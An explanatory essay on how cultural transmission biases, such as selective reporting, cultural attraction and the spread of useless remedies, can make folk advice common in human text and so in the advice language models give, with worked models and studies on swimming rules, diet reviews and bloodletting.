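# How cultural transmission biases in text corpora shape the advice language models give

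## How advice can spread without being accurate

Folk advice is practical advice that people pass on without anyone having tested it systematically, so it may be right or wrong. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn to write from enormous collections of human text, and a good deal of that text contains folk advice. People now ask these programs what to eat, how to invest and when to see a doctor. It therefore matters whether advice can become common in human writing for reasons that have little to do with whether it works, and whether a model trained on that writing repeats it. Psychologists and anthropologists were studying the first question long before language models existed.

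The rule that you should wait after a meal before you swim has been repeated for more than a century, with different waiting times. IFLScience, a science news site, found an early version in the 1908 handbook *Scouting for Boys*, which advised waiting an hour and a half and warned of cramp and drowning. Barry Popik's *Wait an hour after eating before going swimming* collects clippings from American newspapers of the 1920s that advised waiting two hours, a rule backed by bodies including the Illinois department of health and the American Red Cross. *No, you don't have to wait 30 minutes after eating before swimming* (Bever, 2026) set out to correct a half-hour version for readers of the *Washington Post*.

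There is little evidence for the rule against swimming soon after eating. Chambers, Quan and colleagues (2011), in *American Red Cross Scientific Advisory Committee Scientific Review*, searched the literature from 1960 onwards and found no reported case in which eating before a swim had caused or contributed to a drowning. The experiments they found are old and small. In one from 1968, twelve competitive swimmers ate a large meal and then swam 200 yards half an hour, one hour or two hours later. Across 192 trials there were four cases of nausea, one of regurgitation and no stomach cramps. Medical News Today did report on a Tokyo study of 536 autopsies whose findings a journal editor took to support a link between eating and drowning. But autopsies cover only people who died, so they cannot show how many others swim after eating and come to no harm. The rule is better described as unsupported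 than disproved, and the Red Cross later corrected the advice it had helped spread.

Accuracy explains little of the success of the rule that children should wait half an hour after eating before they swim. It is better explained by the fact that the rule is short, includes a number, concerns the death of a child, and requires only half an hour of boredom. The rule also never seems to fail, because it appears to have protected every child who waits and does not drown.

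Transmissibility is how readily people notice, remember and pass on a piece of content, regardless of its accuracy. A content bias is a tendency to remember or pass on one kind of content more than another, such as threats more than reassurances. Warnings may spread partly because they make the person giving them seem knowledgeable. In *Threat-Related Information Suggests Competence*, Boyer and Parren (2015) asked participants in five studies which of two sources knew more, when only one had mentioned a danger. Participants tended to choose the source that gave the warning, and a general preference for negative material did not explain this.

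*The cultural ecology of social media* (Acerbi, 2026) focuses on why people choose to post one thing and not countless others, since every item online is about equally easy to copy. The choice often depends on the poster's reputation or standing in a group. On the BBC's website, for example, the most-read news was about accidents and disasters, while the most-shared news was about social welfare and science. A training corpus records what people chose to post, which may differ from what they liked to read.

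The standard way to study content biases is a transmission chain, an experiment in which each participant receives the previous one's output and passes on their own. Acerbi (2022), in *From Storytelling to Facebook*, describes it as the broken telephone game in a laboratory. The participants can now be language models as well as people. The psychologist Frederic Bartlett popularised the method with his 1932 book *Remembering*, in which retold stories drifted towards what the tellers already expected. *Autonomous language-image generation loops converge to generic visual motifs* connects this pattern with later work on convergence to learners' prior expectations.

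### Copied more often, or rebuilt alike

There are two accounts of how the ideas in a population change. In the selection account, people copy what they hear more or less faithfully, but they copy some versions more often than others. In the attraction account, people seldom copy. They take in part of what they hear and rebuild the rest from memory, habit and interest. Because these are similar from person to person, the rebuilt versions are similar too. The entry on cultural attractors in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science applies both accounts to a folktale. A teller who has heard several versions might use the most memorable one as a model. Or the teller might construct a new version each time, and the limits of memory would push it towards the same canonical form that other tellers reach.

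Either account could explain the swimming rule. Waits of two hours and of thirty minutes may both have been in circulation, with parents repeating the shorter one more because children would put up with it. Or people who heard "two hours" may have remembered only that one should wait a while, and filled in a handy figure. A few printed versions are not enough to show which happened, and the problem is general. Mesoudi (2020), in *Cultural selection and biased transformation*, simulated a population under each process and found that both produced the same steady climb to the favoured value. The spread of a saying is therefore not evidence that people selected it.

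People who pass on a message may rebuild it from what they already know instead of copying it. Claidière, Scott-Phillips and Sperber (2014), in *How Darwinian is cultural evolution?*, give the example of a lecturer who misspells a word on the board. A student taking notes writes it correctly because she knows the spelling. Even when exact copying is easy, many people don't do it. Acerbi describes a study of Facebook posts from 2009 to 2011, when users had to copy and paste a text by hand to pass it on. One political message appeared in identical form more than 470,000 times, yet on average 11 copies in every 100 differed from their original, and many of the changes were deliberate.

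Experiments can separate the effects of selection and alteration by allowing only one of them. Acerbi and Mesoudi (2015), in *If we are all cultural Darwinians what's the fuss about?*, discuss a pair of studies in which Kimmo Eriksson and Julie Coultas passed disgusting and less disgusting stories along chains of participants. In one study, participants retold the stories from memory and could change them. In the other, they could only choose whether to read a story and whether to pass it on unaltered. The more disgusting material survived better in both studies. The less disgusting material disappeared completely when participants could only choose, but some of it survived when they could only retell, which suggests that selection was the stronger force there. This single comparison, on one kind of story, is hardly enough to show which process dominates in practical advice.

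### A two-version calculation

A small calculation shows how advice can settle at a high level through rebuilding alone. Suppose a piece of advice exists in an accurate version and a folk version, and everyone who hears it retells it once. With probability 0.2 a person who heard the accurate version retells the folk one. With probability 0.05 a person who heard the folk version retells the accurate one. If p is the share of people with the folk version now, the share after the next retelling is

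0.95p + 0.2(1 − p) = 0.2 + 0.75p.

The folk version's share, p, stops changing when p = 0.2 + 0.75p, which gives p = 0.2/(0.2 + 0.05) = 0.8. Each retelling closes a quarter of the remaining gap to 80%, so the starting point soon matters little. If everyone begins with the accurate version, the folk version holds 20% after one retelling, 61% after five and about 75% after ten. If everyone begins with the folk version, its share falls to 81% after ten. The result depends only on the two probabilities, not on which version is true, so if they were swapped, the accurate version would settle at 80%.

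Under selection alone, nobody changes a version, but people pass on some versions more often than others. If they pass on the folk version 1.2 times as often as the accurate one, the odds in favour of the folk version grow by a fifth each round. Starting from a 1% share, it passes 80% after 33 rounds and keeps rising towards 100%. If it starts at zero, it stays there, because selection can only spread a version that already exists, whereas rebuilding can produce one from nothing.

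Selection and attraction can also work against each other. If the probabilities of change stay as they were, but careful people pass on the accurate version twice as often as the folk one, the folk version still settles at 37%. Joseph Henrich and Robert Boyd built a model in which selection decided the outcome however strong the attraction was. Nicolas Claidière and Dan Sperber replied, as Acerbi and Mesoudi recount, that this result depends on attractors that nobody ever leaves once near them. When people can switch from either version to the other, as in the 37% example, both forces affect the final mixture.

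Claidière and colleagues generalize such calculations with a table that has a row and a column for each version. Each cell gives the average number of new instances of the column's version that one instance of the row's version produces at the next step. Their example is the word "data", which English borrowed from Latin. Each pronunciation, "dar-ta" or "day-ta", produces five more of its own kind. But "dar-ta" also produces four of "day-ta", which sounds more natural to English speakers, while "day-ta" produces only 0.1 of "dar-ta". If one speaker in a thousand says "day-ta" at the start, its share eventually settles at 86%. (At the balance point, the ratio of "day-ta" to "dar-ta" is the square root of 4/0.1, or about 6.3 to 1.) Selection is the special case in which versions produce almost nothing but themselves, so only the numbers on the table's diagonal matter. This is the basis for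 the claim that selection is a kind of attraction rather than a rival to it.

The numbers in the "data" table are invented, like those in the two-version sum. Models of this sort can show that something is possible, but not that it happened. In *Culture without copying or selection*, Acerbi, Charbonneau and colleagues (2021) scattered 100 imaginary items over a square and replaced them all at every step. Each new item took a randomly chosen old one as its starting point and tended to land nearer the centre. The population became stable without faithful copying or any preference for which items to copy. So a piece of advice could have stayed recognisable for a century without people passing it on faithfully or checking it.

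### Disputes over the word "attractor"

Buskell (2017), in *What are cultural attractors?*, objects that the theory's proponents use "attractor" in four senses. It can mean a pattern in how individuals transform what they receive, a point around which versions cluster, a version whose share is growing, or the balance at which a population comes to rest. Buskell uses an earlier model of smoking by Claidière and Sperber to show that something can be an attractor in one sense but not in another. Learners in the model prefer to imitate people who smoke ten cigarettes a day, but then adjust what they learn towards either five or twenty-five. If the preference is strong enough, the population gathers around ten, even though nobody adjusts towards ten.

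The two-version calculation has the same problem. Individuals lean towards the folk version, so it is an attractor in the sense of a transformation pattern. Claidière and colleagues define an attractor as any type whose relative frequency tends to increase, and by that definition the folk version is an attractor if it starts at 10% but not if it starts at 90%. The resting point is a four-to-one mixture of the two versions, not a single version. Buskell's objection is right, and the remedy is to specify which sense is meant. Here, an attractor is the version towards which repeated transmission tends, or the value towards which a measurable property of a text tends, such as its length or how positive it is.

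Acerbi and Mesoudi had already objected that the term "attraction" was used too broadly. If it covers every change that has a direction, including selection, they think it adds little to the older term "cultural evolution". They prefer a narrower meaning, in which cultural attraction is the process by which people change what they pass on in similar directions, so that different versions converge. This meaning is also more useful for tracing advice. Smaldino, in *The Varieties of Cultural Selection*, reverses the 2014 claim and classifies attraction as a form of selection.

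Morin (2016), in *Reasons to be fussy about cultural evolution*, defends a theory of cultural transmission against Acerbi and Mesoudi and against an earlier review by Buskell. If a photocopier makes every copy slightly darker than its original, and each copy is fed back in, the page eventually turns black. The machine then copies that page perfectly, so a visitor would think it was a good photocopier, even though it copies only one kind of page well. Morin suggests that human transmission may look faithful for the same reason, because the traditions we see have already reached a form people reproduce easily. Medieval scribes, for example, introduced many errors while trying to correct the text in front of them, so the skill they used to repair manuscripts also damaged some.

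This is a good defence of the idea that one mechanism can both preserve and distort. It does not resolve the ambiguity that Buskell raised a year later, which has since led Mesoudi to avoid the word "attraction". Morin also grants that his own study of portraits, in which painters over time turned their sitters' eyes towards the viewer, cannot show whether painters copied the most successful pictures or each adjusted an inherited style. Either process can make folk advice common without making it accurate, and in most real cases nobody knows how much each contributes.

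### From human text to a model's answer

Language models are trained in two stages. In pretraining, the model repeatedly predicts the next word in a vast collection of web pages, books and other documents, called the pretraining corpus. After each prediction, the training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the word that actually came next slightly more probable. The procedure does not check whether sentences are true. The model becomes good at estimating how people continue a given kind of text, so a question in the style of a parents' forum leads to a different continuation from one in the style of a paediatrics journal. In post-training, developers turn this text predictor into an assistant by training it further on example answers, people's ratings of competing answers, or automatic rewards. This can make folk advice less likely to appear if the people who write the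 examples and give the ratings recognise when it is wrong, but it can also make it more likely if raters like answers that sound familiar and confident.

A corpus overrepresents a piece of advice when the advice makes up a larger share of the relevant text than a stated baseline, such as the share of experts who would give it. A model amplifies the advice when it gives it more often than it appears in the relevant training text, and dampens it when it gives it less often. Suppose the folk answer to a question fills 60% of the relevant text, but only 5% of experts would give it. The corpus overrepresents the folk answer. A model that gives it 80% of the time amplifies it, and one that gives it 10% of the time dampens it, while still giving it twice as often as experts do. If 60% of experts would give the folk answer, the corpus would not overrepresent it, but the first model would still amplify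 it, because amplification is measured against the training text rather than expert opinion.

A model can amplify folk advice without having any special bias towards it. Suppose one word decides between a folk answer and an alternative, and the trained model gives the folk word a probability of 60%. A program that always prints the most probable word will give the folk answer every time. Many programs instead draw the word at random, after sharpening the probabilities with a setting called temperature (T). The program raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they sum to one. At T = 0.3, the 60% becomes 79%.

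Measuring the share of the text that supports a piece of advice is difficult because some texts repeat the advice in order to reject it. Bever's article and the Red Cross review both do this with the swimming rule, and simply counting the phrase would wrongly include both as support.

The suspicion that people's habits of transmission shape what chatbots advise rests on four links, and each can hold or fail separately.

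1. People favour some advice regardless of its accuracy. The swimming rule illustrates this link, but one example that everybody already knows to be a myth is weak evidence about advice in general.
2. Text corpora overrepresent that advice. This does not follow from its popularity in conversation, since experts, journalists and encyclopedia editors write a great deal too, and much of what they write about folk advice corrects it.
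3. Models repeat the advice when someone asks them what to do. They need not amplify it for this to matter: a model that gives a bad answer to one person in ten still gives it to a great many people.
4. Reuse of text that models have written strengthens the advice further. People post models' answers online, where developers of later models may collect them, and models also summarise and rewrite one another's output. Chains of models have attractors of their own, which experimenters have begun to measure, and these need not lie where the human ones do.

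## Ineffective remedies and favourable diet reviews

The swimming rule never seems to fail, so nobody has much reason to drop it. Someone who takes a useless remedy, by contrast, stays ill, can notice this, and can stop. Yet useless or harmful treatments have been common in most times and places. Tanaka, Kendal and Laland (2009), in *From Traditional Medicine to Witchcraft*, report that Malaysian authorities rejected 37.3% of nearly 25,000 applications to register traditional medicines because the products were unsafe or ineffective. To explain such figures, the researchers built a mathematical model in which a remedy can spread because it does not work.

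### Useless remedies stay on show longer

In the model, someone who is ill tries a remedy where other ill people can see it. Some of them copy it and become demonstrators in turn. They do not judge the remedy first, because that is hard without knowing whether the demonstrator has the same illness and whether they would have recovered anyway. Judgement enters the model only once people are using the remedy. They may give it up, and they do so sooner if they are slow to recover, which works against useless remedies.

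The number of people whom one demonstrator converts is the rate of conversion multiplied by the expected time spent demonstrating. In the simplest version, people fall ill once and put the remedy away when they recover. Demonstration then ends with recovery, abandonment or death. If each of these happens at a constant rate, the expected time until one of them happens is one divided by the sum of the rates. Write c for converts per year of demonstration, s for the rate of natural recovery, t for what the remedy adds to it, h for the rate of abandonment and m for the death rate. The expected number of converts, which Tanaka and colleagues call the remedy's cultural fitness, is

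w = c / (s + t + h + m).

A remedy with w above 1 can spread, and one with w below 1 dies out.

A simplified example with illustrative numbers, ignoring deaths, shows how a useless remedy can beat a good one. Suppose users demonstrate a remedy until they recover or abandon it, and win converts at a rate of 12 a year while they do. The illness clears up by itself at a rate of 6 a year, so it lasts two months on average. Users abandon a useless remedy at a rate of 2 a year, so they demonstrate it for an average of an eighth of a year, about six and a half weeks, and win 12/8 = 1.5 converts each. A good remedy halves the length of the illness by raising the recovery rate to 12 a year, and its users abandon it at a rate of only 0.5 a year. They demonstrate it for about four weeks and win 12/12.5 = 0.96 converts each, so it dies out. Even if nobody abandoned the good remedy, each user would win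 12/12 = 1 convert, just enough to replace themselves.

Harmful remedies can also spread well. Tanaka and colleagues let the abandonment rate fall exponentially as recovery speeds up, with baseline values that give h = 40.17 × e^(−0.5(s + t)). A remedy that slows recovery from 6 to 4 then has an abandonment rate of about 5.4 and gains about 1.27 converts, more than the good remedy in the example. Here s and t affect w only through their sum, and w peaks where that sum is 6. Raising the recovery rate by one unit ends demonstration sooner but also lowers abandonment by about 0.5h, and the two effects cancel when h = 2. The remedy that spreads best therefore has no effect on an illness that clears up at a rate of 6, slows recovery from one that clears up at 8, and speeds recovery considerably from one that clears up at 2.

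The peak falls exactly at useless remedies because Tanaka and colleagues chose the baseline of 40.17 to put it there. The direction in which the peak moves is more informative. If users are half as ready to quit, it moves to a total recovery rate of about 4.6, which means a harmful remedy for the illness in the example. People may be slower to quit when custom favours a remedy or when it took a lot of effort to learn.

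Two changes to the scenario favour remedies that work. In the first, people keep using a remedy after they recover, and these healthy users also win converts, though at a lower rate than sick users. In the second, the illness comes back. The table adds these changes to the same illustrative example. Where healthy users win converts, they win 1.2 a year, and where the illness recurs, it does so at a rate of 2 a year.

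| Situation | Useless remedy: converts per user | Good remedy: converts per user |
|---|---|---|
| One illness, users demonstrate only while ill | 1.5 | 0.96 |
| One illness, users also demonstrate after recovery | 1.95 | 3.26 |
| Recurring illness, users demonstrate only while ill | 2.4 | 4.14 |
| The same, but the good remedy also cuts relapses to 0.2 a year | 2.4 | 1.32 |

Demonstration after recovery helps the good remedy because 96% of its users recover before they give it up, and they then keep using it for two years on average. Only 75% of the useless remedy's users recover while still using it, and they drop it after another six months. The good remedy catches up once each healthy user converts about 0.35 people a year, far fewer than the 12 converted by each sick user. When the illness recurs, users who recovered quickly can demonstrate the remedy again the next time they fall ill.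 The good remedy's users stick with it between bouts and demonstrate it through 4.3 episodes on average, compared with 1.6 for the useless one.

The last row of the table shows that preventive remedies are at a disadvantage, because a remedy that stops an illness from coming back gives its users few occasions to show it to others. Tanaka and colleagues draw the same conclusion from their own figures. They also predict that treatments people use only when sick will tend to be less effective than those they also use when well.

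Remedies can also die out by chance. In the illustrative example, the useless remedy gains 1.5 converts per user, but if it starts with a single inventor, it dies out two-thirds of the time because the inventor may recover or quit before anyone copies it. Good remedies with a w above 1 can die out the same way, so a community can lose a working cure even if no one misjudged it.

Tanaka and colleagues point to real treatments that seem to fit their model, such as a drink of rotting snakes for leprosy and burning the legs of lame horses, which owners in many countries still do although trials have found it ineffective. These examples show that odd remedies exist, but several other theories would also account for them, so they don't establish how often the process occurs outside the model. The rates in the model are assumptions. The model describes how advice spreads among people and applies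 to written text only by analogy, since someone with a long illness has more months in which to post about what they are trying.

The most questionable assumption is that people copy remedies without judging them, since a sick person can ask others whether a remedy worked. Tanaka and colleagues concede that such conversations could sometimes cancel the advantage of useless remedies, but they doubt that people's reports are reliable enough to do so in medicine. Five years later, another group measured the reliability of one kind of report.

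### Who writes a diet review

Most treatments help some people and fail others. If the people who do well are more likely to talk about it, a treatment will have a better reputation than it deserves, even if everybody tells the truth. De Barra, Eriksson and Strimling tested this in *How Feedback Biases Give Ineffective Medical Treatments a Good Reputation* (2014) by comparing about 1,900 Amazon reviews of diets and fertility treatments with clinical data.

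Their example of a diet was Atkins, a low-carbohydrate diet whose book had more reviews than any other diet book on the site. Of 1,359 reviews posted by November 2012, 587 gave both a weight change and how long it took. In three clinical trials, people on the diet lost about 7 kg on average over six months and regained about 2 kg over the next six. Reviewers reported an average loss of about 25 kg after six months and 20 kg after a year.

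One of the trial teams also shared its individual records, allowing a comparison of the whole range of results. At six months, 19 of the 71 women in the trial (27%) had lost 10 kg or more. Among reviewers who had dieted for about that long, 64 of 69 (93%) had done so. The trial participants should have done better, since they had received the book and also met a dietitian weekly for the first eight weeks.

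The gap is so wide that embarrassment that keeps failed dieters from writing reviews may not explain all of it. The odds of losing at least 10 kg were 64 to 5 among reviewers and 19 to 52 in the trial. For selective reporting alone to produce that difference, dieters who lost that much would have to be about 35 times as likely to write a review as those who lost less.

Fake reviews are another possible explanation for the overstated weight losses. De Barra and colleagues reasoned that people with a stake in the book's sales would post fakes in bursts, for instance just after a new edition. They sorted the reviews by date into ten groups, covering 1996 to 2012, and compared each reported loss with what the trial would predict for a diet of that length. The average overstatement was 7.6 kg, and it was at least 6.1 kg in every group. This average is smaller than the gap at six months because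 most reviews came from people only a few weeks into the diet. The consistency across groups is evidence against bursts of fakes, but the test would not detect fakes posted at a steady rate.

It is harder to rule out that reviewers differed from trial participants. The trial enrolled only overweight and obese women who had not reached menopause, whereas anyone could post a review, including very heavy people with more to lose. Reviewers who reported on six months of dieting had also mostly kept to the diet for that long, while a trial normally keeps weighing people who have stopped following it. De Barra and colleagues partly answer this by noting that the diet's average effect was similar across the three trials, which had studied different populations. Reviewers may have reported their lowest weight, but this would explain little of their greater weight loss, because the average woman in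 the trial had lost only 8.3 kg at her lightest. The researchers could not check reviewers' starting weights or how many people who failed on the diet posted no review.

Their fertility comparison is less dramatic but in some ways more convincing, because becoming pregnant is harder to exaggerate than losing weight. They collected 552 reviews of four herbal or vitamin products with no good evidence of any effect in the general population, and compared them with a German study that followed women trying to conceive. In roughly the first month of use, 100 of 190 reviewers (53%) reported a pregnancy, compared with 129 of 340 women (38%) in the first cycle of the German study. The figures were 43% and 30% in the second month, and 37% and 26% in the third, when chance could explain the difference.

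Here a woman who conceived in the first month would need to be only about 1.8 times as likely to write a review as one who did not. The real preference for reporting success is probably stronger, because the reviewers were less likely to conceive to begin with. Those who mentioned how long they had been trying had a median of a year, whereas the German study had excluded couples with known fertility problems and taught the women to time intercourse. However, the study counted only pregnancies that a clinician had confirmed, while the reviews could include mistaken home tests, which would make the real preference weaker.

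In three online experiments, the tone of diet reviews seems to have persuaded people more than the weight losses reported. About 100 participants in each experiment looked at two diet books, each with three reviews, and said which diet they would begin. One book had typical Amazon reviews, averaging 4.4 stars. For the other, the researchers selected less enthusiastic reviews, averaging 3.5 stars, and edited the weight losses to match the trials. Participants strongly preferred the book with the typical reviews, even when both sets reported similar losses and differed only in enthusiasm. When the reviews were equally enthusiastic and only the weight losses differed, participants showed no detectable preference. The choice was hypothetical, and people about to start a diet might pay more attention to the numbers.

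This study is relevant to language models' advice mainly because it measures a distortion in product reviews, a kind of ordinary web text that developers include in pretraining corpora. Losses of 10 kg or more were over three times as common in the Amazon reviews as in the trial. A model that imitated these reviews perfectly would learn the inflated figure, even if every reviewer was honest. Whether failed dieters kept quiet or reviewers were unusual from the start, a typical reader who takes up the diet should expect to lose less than the reviewers did. But the study covered only one shop's reviews, not the full mixture of text in a corpus.

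### When the worse treatment gets the better name

If every treatment received the same flattery, people could still pick the best one by comparing reputations. De Barra and colleagues used a simple model to show that this fails, because the size of the distortion depends on how widely a treatment's outcomes are spread. Let x be the outcome that a person gets and f(x) the probability that someone with that outcome reports it, which rises as x gets better. The average outcome in the reports is the average of x·f(x) divided by the average of f(x). This can be rewritten as

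reported average = true average + Cov(x, f(x)) / average of f(x).

The covariance, Cov, measures how strongly better outcomes are associated with more reporting. If everybody gets the same outcome, it is zero and the treatment's reputation is accurate. Suppose everyone on one diet loses 5 kg, while on another diet half the people lose 15 kg and half gain 5 kg. The average loss is 5 kg on both diets. If 60% of those who lost weight on the second diet write a review and 10% of those who gained weight do, its reviewers report an average loss of about 12 kg.

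The same mechanism can give a worse treatment a higher share of favourable reports than a better one. Suppose two treatments each help 60 of every 100 patients. The other 40 stay the same on the better treatment but deteriorate on the worse one. Half of those who improve talk about it, as do 20% of those who stay the same and 2.5% of those who deteriorate. The better treatment then produces 30 favourable reports and 8 indifferent ones, so 79% are favourable. The worse treatment produces 30 favourable reports and one complaint, so 97% are favourable. The worse treatment gets the higher share because patients who deteriorate are less likely to talk about it than patients who stay the same.

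De Barra and colleagues proved more generally that, for any treatment with varying outcomes, there is a strictly worse hypothetical one that would look better under some pattern of reporting. The proof shows that such reversals are possible, not how often they happen with real treatments. Because it assumes that learners have an unlimited number of honest reports, collecting more reviews of the same kind would not solve the problem.

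### Why failures do not add up

Selective reporting explains why people try a bad remedy, but not why they still believe in it after seeing it fail. *When Rituals Fail* (Hong, 2025) examines why repeated failures seldom ended belief in rain ceremonies, divination and healing rites. One reason is that believers can blame something other than the ritual. The anthropologist E. E. Evans-Pritchard listed eight explanations that the Azande of central Africa gave when their poison oracle was wrong, among them a broken taboo, witchcraft and poison that was too old.

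Many writers have treated such excuses as a complete defence, but Hong argues that they only slow the loss of belief. Let h be the belief that a treatment works, and a the assumption that everything else was in order. If both are true, the treatment succeeds. After a failure, a rational believer's confidence becomes

P(h | failure) = P(h) × (1 − P(a | h)) / (1 − P(a | h) × P(h)).

Someone who is 95% sure that a treatment works would still be 90% sure after one failure if they thought there was an even chance that something else was wrong. If they had been 90% sure that everything else was in order, the same failure would lower their confidence to 66%. Plausible alternative explanations for failure therefore protect the belief, but repeated failures still weaken it. With even chances each time, five failures in a row would lower the person's confidence from 95% to 37%.

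Patients rarely see a worthless treatment fail five times in a row, because they often recover without help. The formula is based on the assumption that such a treatment always fails. In the earlier example, three quarters of the people on the useless remedy recover while still using it, and each may count that as a success. Believing in a treatment can also make patients feel better, which strengthens the belief. Hong (2021) modelled this loop for traditional healing.

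People who do have doubts tend to keep them private. They forget failures or leave them out when telling the story, much as failed dieters leave no review. Neighbours see others still using a treatment and assume they trust it, when some are only following custom or being cautious. Social scientists call this pluralistic ignorance. Without written records or controlled trials, nobody can count how often a treatment fails.

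The account is plausible, and some evidence supports its less familiar half, the claim that failure does weaken belief. Many followers of the Millerite movement in nineteenth-century America left after the world failed to end on the predicted day, and interviews with Christians have found that unanswered prayers lead some to doubt. But much of the theory has not been tested directly. Hong also leaves open why people who kept using bad medicines for centuries worked out how to remove the poison from certain food plants, when the conditions for learning were equally poor. One possible factor is that some practices feel as though they ought to work. *Cognitive appeal promotes the persistence of inefficient solutions* offers experimental evidence that such appeal can be enough to keep an ineffective practice going.

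### Bloodletting

For more than two thousand years, European healers drew blood from patients with almost every kind of complaint. Selective reporting may have helped keep the practice going. De Barra and colleagues note that bleeding is most dangerous to people who are already weak. A doctor who forgot the patients who died would find that the remaining patients he had bled looked healthier than those he had not. Selective reporting does not explain why people first thought of bleeding patients.

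Miton, Claidière and Mercier (2015), in *Universal cognitive mechanisms explain the cultural success of bloodletting*, propose that the idea of bloodletting is itself attractive to human minds. In a large archive of ethnographic writing, they found therapeutic bloodletting in 60 cultures, across every inhabited continent. In a sample of 60 cultures that included only one from each cultural region, 15 practised it, so they are unlikely to have all inherited it from a common source. The prestige of Greek and Roman physicians cannot explain a practice that unrelated peoples took up in different ways and for different ailments. Some details do recur, such as drawing the blood from the part of the body that hurt, which 11 of the 14 cultures with enough information did at least sometimes.

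Miton and colleagues then ran transmission chains in the United States. Stories that featured bloodletting survived more retellings than stories about some other common therapies. Participants were much more likely to move the cut from elsewhere on the body to the sore spot than to move it away. In another experiment, a story about an accidental cut could turn into a story about bloodletting. This is an example of cultural attraction, and it shows how a remedy could arise where nobody had recommended it.

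American participants have probably heard of bloodletting and may have drawn on what they knew of its history, but that would not explain the shift towards the sore spot, because European healers more often bled patients elsewhere. A more serious limitation is that retelling a story about a treatment is very different from undergoing it. Three quarters of the cultures in the regional sample had no record of bloodletting, so its appeal cannot be overwhelming, even if ethnographers missed some cases.

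The results weaken one argument for the demonstration model. Tanaka and colleagues rejected the idea that bad remedies spread through their appeal, arguing that people would then have to prefer treatments that do not work. But bad remedies can spread this way if people merely like some feature of a treatment, such as a cut made where it hurts, that does not affect whether it works.

Bloodletting also raises the question of why so many old treatments were painful or disgusting when a warm bath would have done at least as much good. De Barra, Cownden and Jansson (2019), in *Aversive medical treatments signal a need for support*, suggest that unpleasant treatment discouraged people from faking illness to get care. In their model, a relative gives up something to provide care and cannot tell the sick from the pretenders. In a simplified case, care takes 1 unit of welfare from the relative and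 gives 6 to a sick person or 1 to a pretender, and equal numbers of each ask for it. If the relative values the other person's benefit at a quarter of their own, helping is worth 0.25 × 3.5 = 0.875 on average, so refusing everyone is better. If the treatment is unpleasant enough to take 1.5 units from the patient, pretenders stop asking. Care for a sick person is still worth 0.25 × 4.5 = 1.125 to the relative, so helping is better than refusing. On this account, the treatment has a social use. The model shows that such an arrangement could be stable, but no measurements exist to set its values.

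Historians argue that bloodletting made sense in the medicine of its time, so explaining it doesn't have to depend on psychology or social life. Drakman (2024), in *The Open Body Closed*, studied 8,807 annual reports by Swedish provincial doctors from 1820 to 1900. These doctors thought of the body as a system of moving fluids, in which blockages caused illness and letting out blood restored the flow. The reports give little support to the textbook explanation that doctors bled patients to restore the balance of the four humours. The Swedish word for "equilibrium" never occurs in them, while the word for "even", which doctors often used of healthy flows, occurs 626 times. In 1845, a farmer came in with an axe wound to the head and almost no pulse. His doctor took the weak pulse as a sign that the blood was not moving and opened a vein at once.

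From about the 1860s, doctors began to picture the body as a closed store of energy, which losing blood could only deplete. Drakman offers this as one reason among several for the end of bloodletting, and admits that she cannot tell from the reports why the picture changed. The decline is hard to explain by universal features of the mind, since those were presumably the same in 1890 as in 1830, when the practice was flourishing. But intuitive appeal can still explain why so many peoples arrived at bloodletting separately, while medical theory can explain why trained doctors in one country relied on it and then stopped. According to the doctors, Swedish peasants went on bleeding themselves for minor complaints after the profession had turned against it.

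Evidence seems to have played a small part in the change. In 1828 the French physician Pierre Louis published statistics showing that bloodletting had only a limited effect on inflammatory diseases, but he still concluded that it "should not be neglected". The main Swedish medical journals contain no debate about whether it worked. Doctors stopped reporting that they had prescribed it and began to describe it as a habit of the ignorant. In 1860 a doctor named Malmberg, who had prescribed bloodletting himself two years before, wrote with satisfaction that he had begun scolding the people in his district who practised this "despicable art".

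## An experiment in which written advice stopped improving

An experiment can test whether intuitive appeal helps a wasteful practice persist, which nobody can do by rerunning the history of bloodletting. In *Cognitive appeal promotes the persistence of inefficient solutions* (September 2026), Ali Seyhun Saral, Manvir Singh, Antoine Jacquet, Haneul Jang and Maxime Derex gave two groups the same invented problem but made a wasteful solution look right to only one of them. People in both groups wrote advice for those who came after them. Over the generations, solutions hardly improved in the group where the wasteful solution looked right, while they got better in the other group.

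People often improve on what they inherit. In *Cumulative Culture*, Derex (2026) uses the term for a process in which innovations build up over generations and improve what people pass on. The review *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs* reports that experimenters have produced this process with paper planes, hand-axes and baskets. If practical advice always improved this way, its age and popularity would be good reasons to trust it.

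### Nine plants and three nutrients

Each of the 480 participants tended a virtual field of nine plants for six rounds. In every round they could hand out up to 16 units of nutrient, which came in three colours. A blue unit cost 2 points, a yellow one 6 and a red one 10, but the participants did not know these prices or the rule that set their score:

score = 72 + (plants fed × a random number from 60 to 100) − cost of nutrients.

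Only feeding every plant and spending few points on nutrients helped. A second unit on the same plant had no benefit, and a nutrient's colour affected only how many points it required. The best solution was one blue unit per plant, which used 18 points and scored 774 on average.

Half the participants saw grey plants in six shapes, and the other half saw the same shapes in colour. Some of the coloured plants were blue, yellow or red, like the nutrients, and the rest were green, purple or orange, each a mix of two of those colours. The colours had no effect on the score, but they suggested a strategy. *The emergence and cultural persistence of ineffective solutions*, an earlier manuscript of the study by Saral, Singh and colleagues, quotes one participant's advice to "match the colours according to colour theory". Giving each plant nutrients of its own colour, or of the two colours that make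 it, costs 98 points, more than five times as much as the optimum, and scores 694 on average. The idea resembles the old belief that a herb shaped like an organ can treat that organ.

The experiment had 20 chains with grey plants and 20 with coloured ones, each with four generations of three people. After the sixth round, everyone completed the sentence "The field yields a higher output when…" for the next generation. Newcomers read three such messages, saw each writer's final score and chose one writer as their adviser. That person's advice and final solution stayed on the screen throughout, so the newcomers did not have to remember them.

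### Scores and costs

With the random part of the score removed, the solutions that people passed on improved by 17.23 points per generation when the plants were grey. When the plants were coloured, they improved by 2.72 points, which chance could explain. The difference was 14.51 points per generation (p = 0.036, meaning that if colour made no difference, fewer than 4% of such experiments would show a difference at least this large). The fitted trend for grey chains rises from about 660 points to 712, nearly halfway to the optimum, while the trend for coloured chains rises from 666 to 674.

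This is good evidence that colour slowed improvement, but not that colour stopped it. The 95% confidence interval for the coloured trend runs from a loss of about 7 points per generation to a gain of about 12, which would be more than two-thirds of the improvement in the grey chains.

The costs are firmer evidence than the scores. They fell by 5.49 points per generation with grey plants and rose by a non-significant 1.55 with coloured ones, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.001). The scoring rule implies that the other 12 or so points of the grey chains' improvement came from feeding more plants. Feeding also accounts for about half of the difference between the two score trends, although colour matching gives nobody a reason to leave a plant unfed. The groups' trends in the number of plants fed did not differ significantly, so this half may be due to chance.

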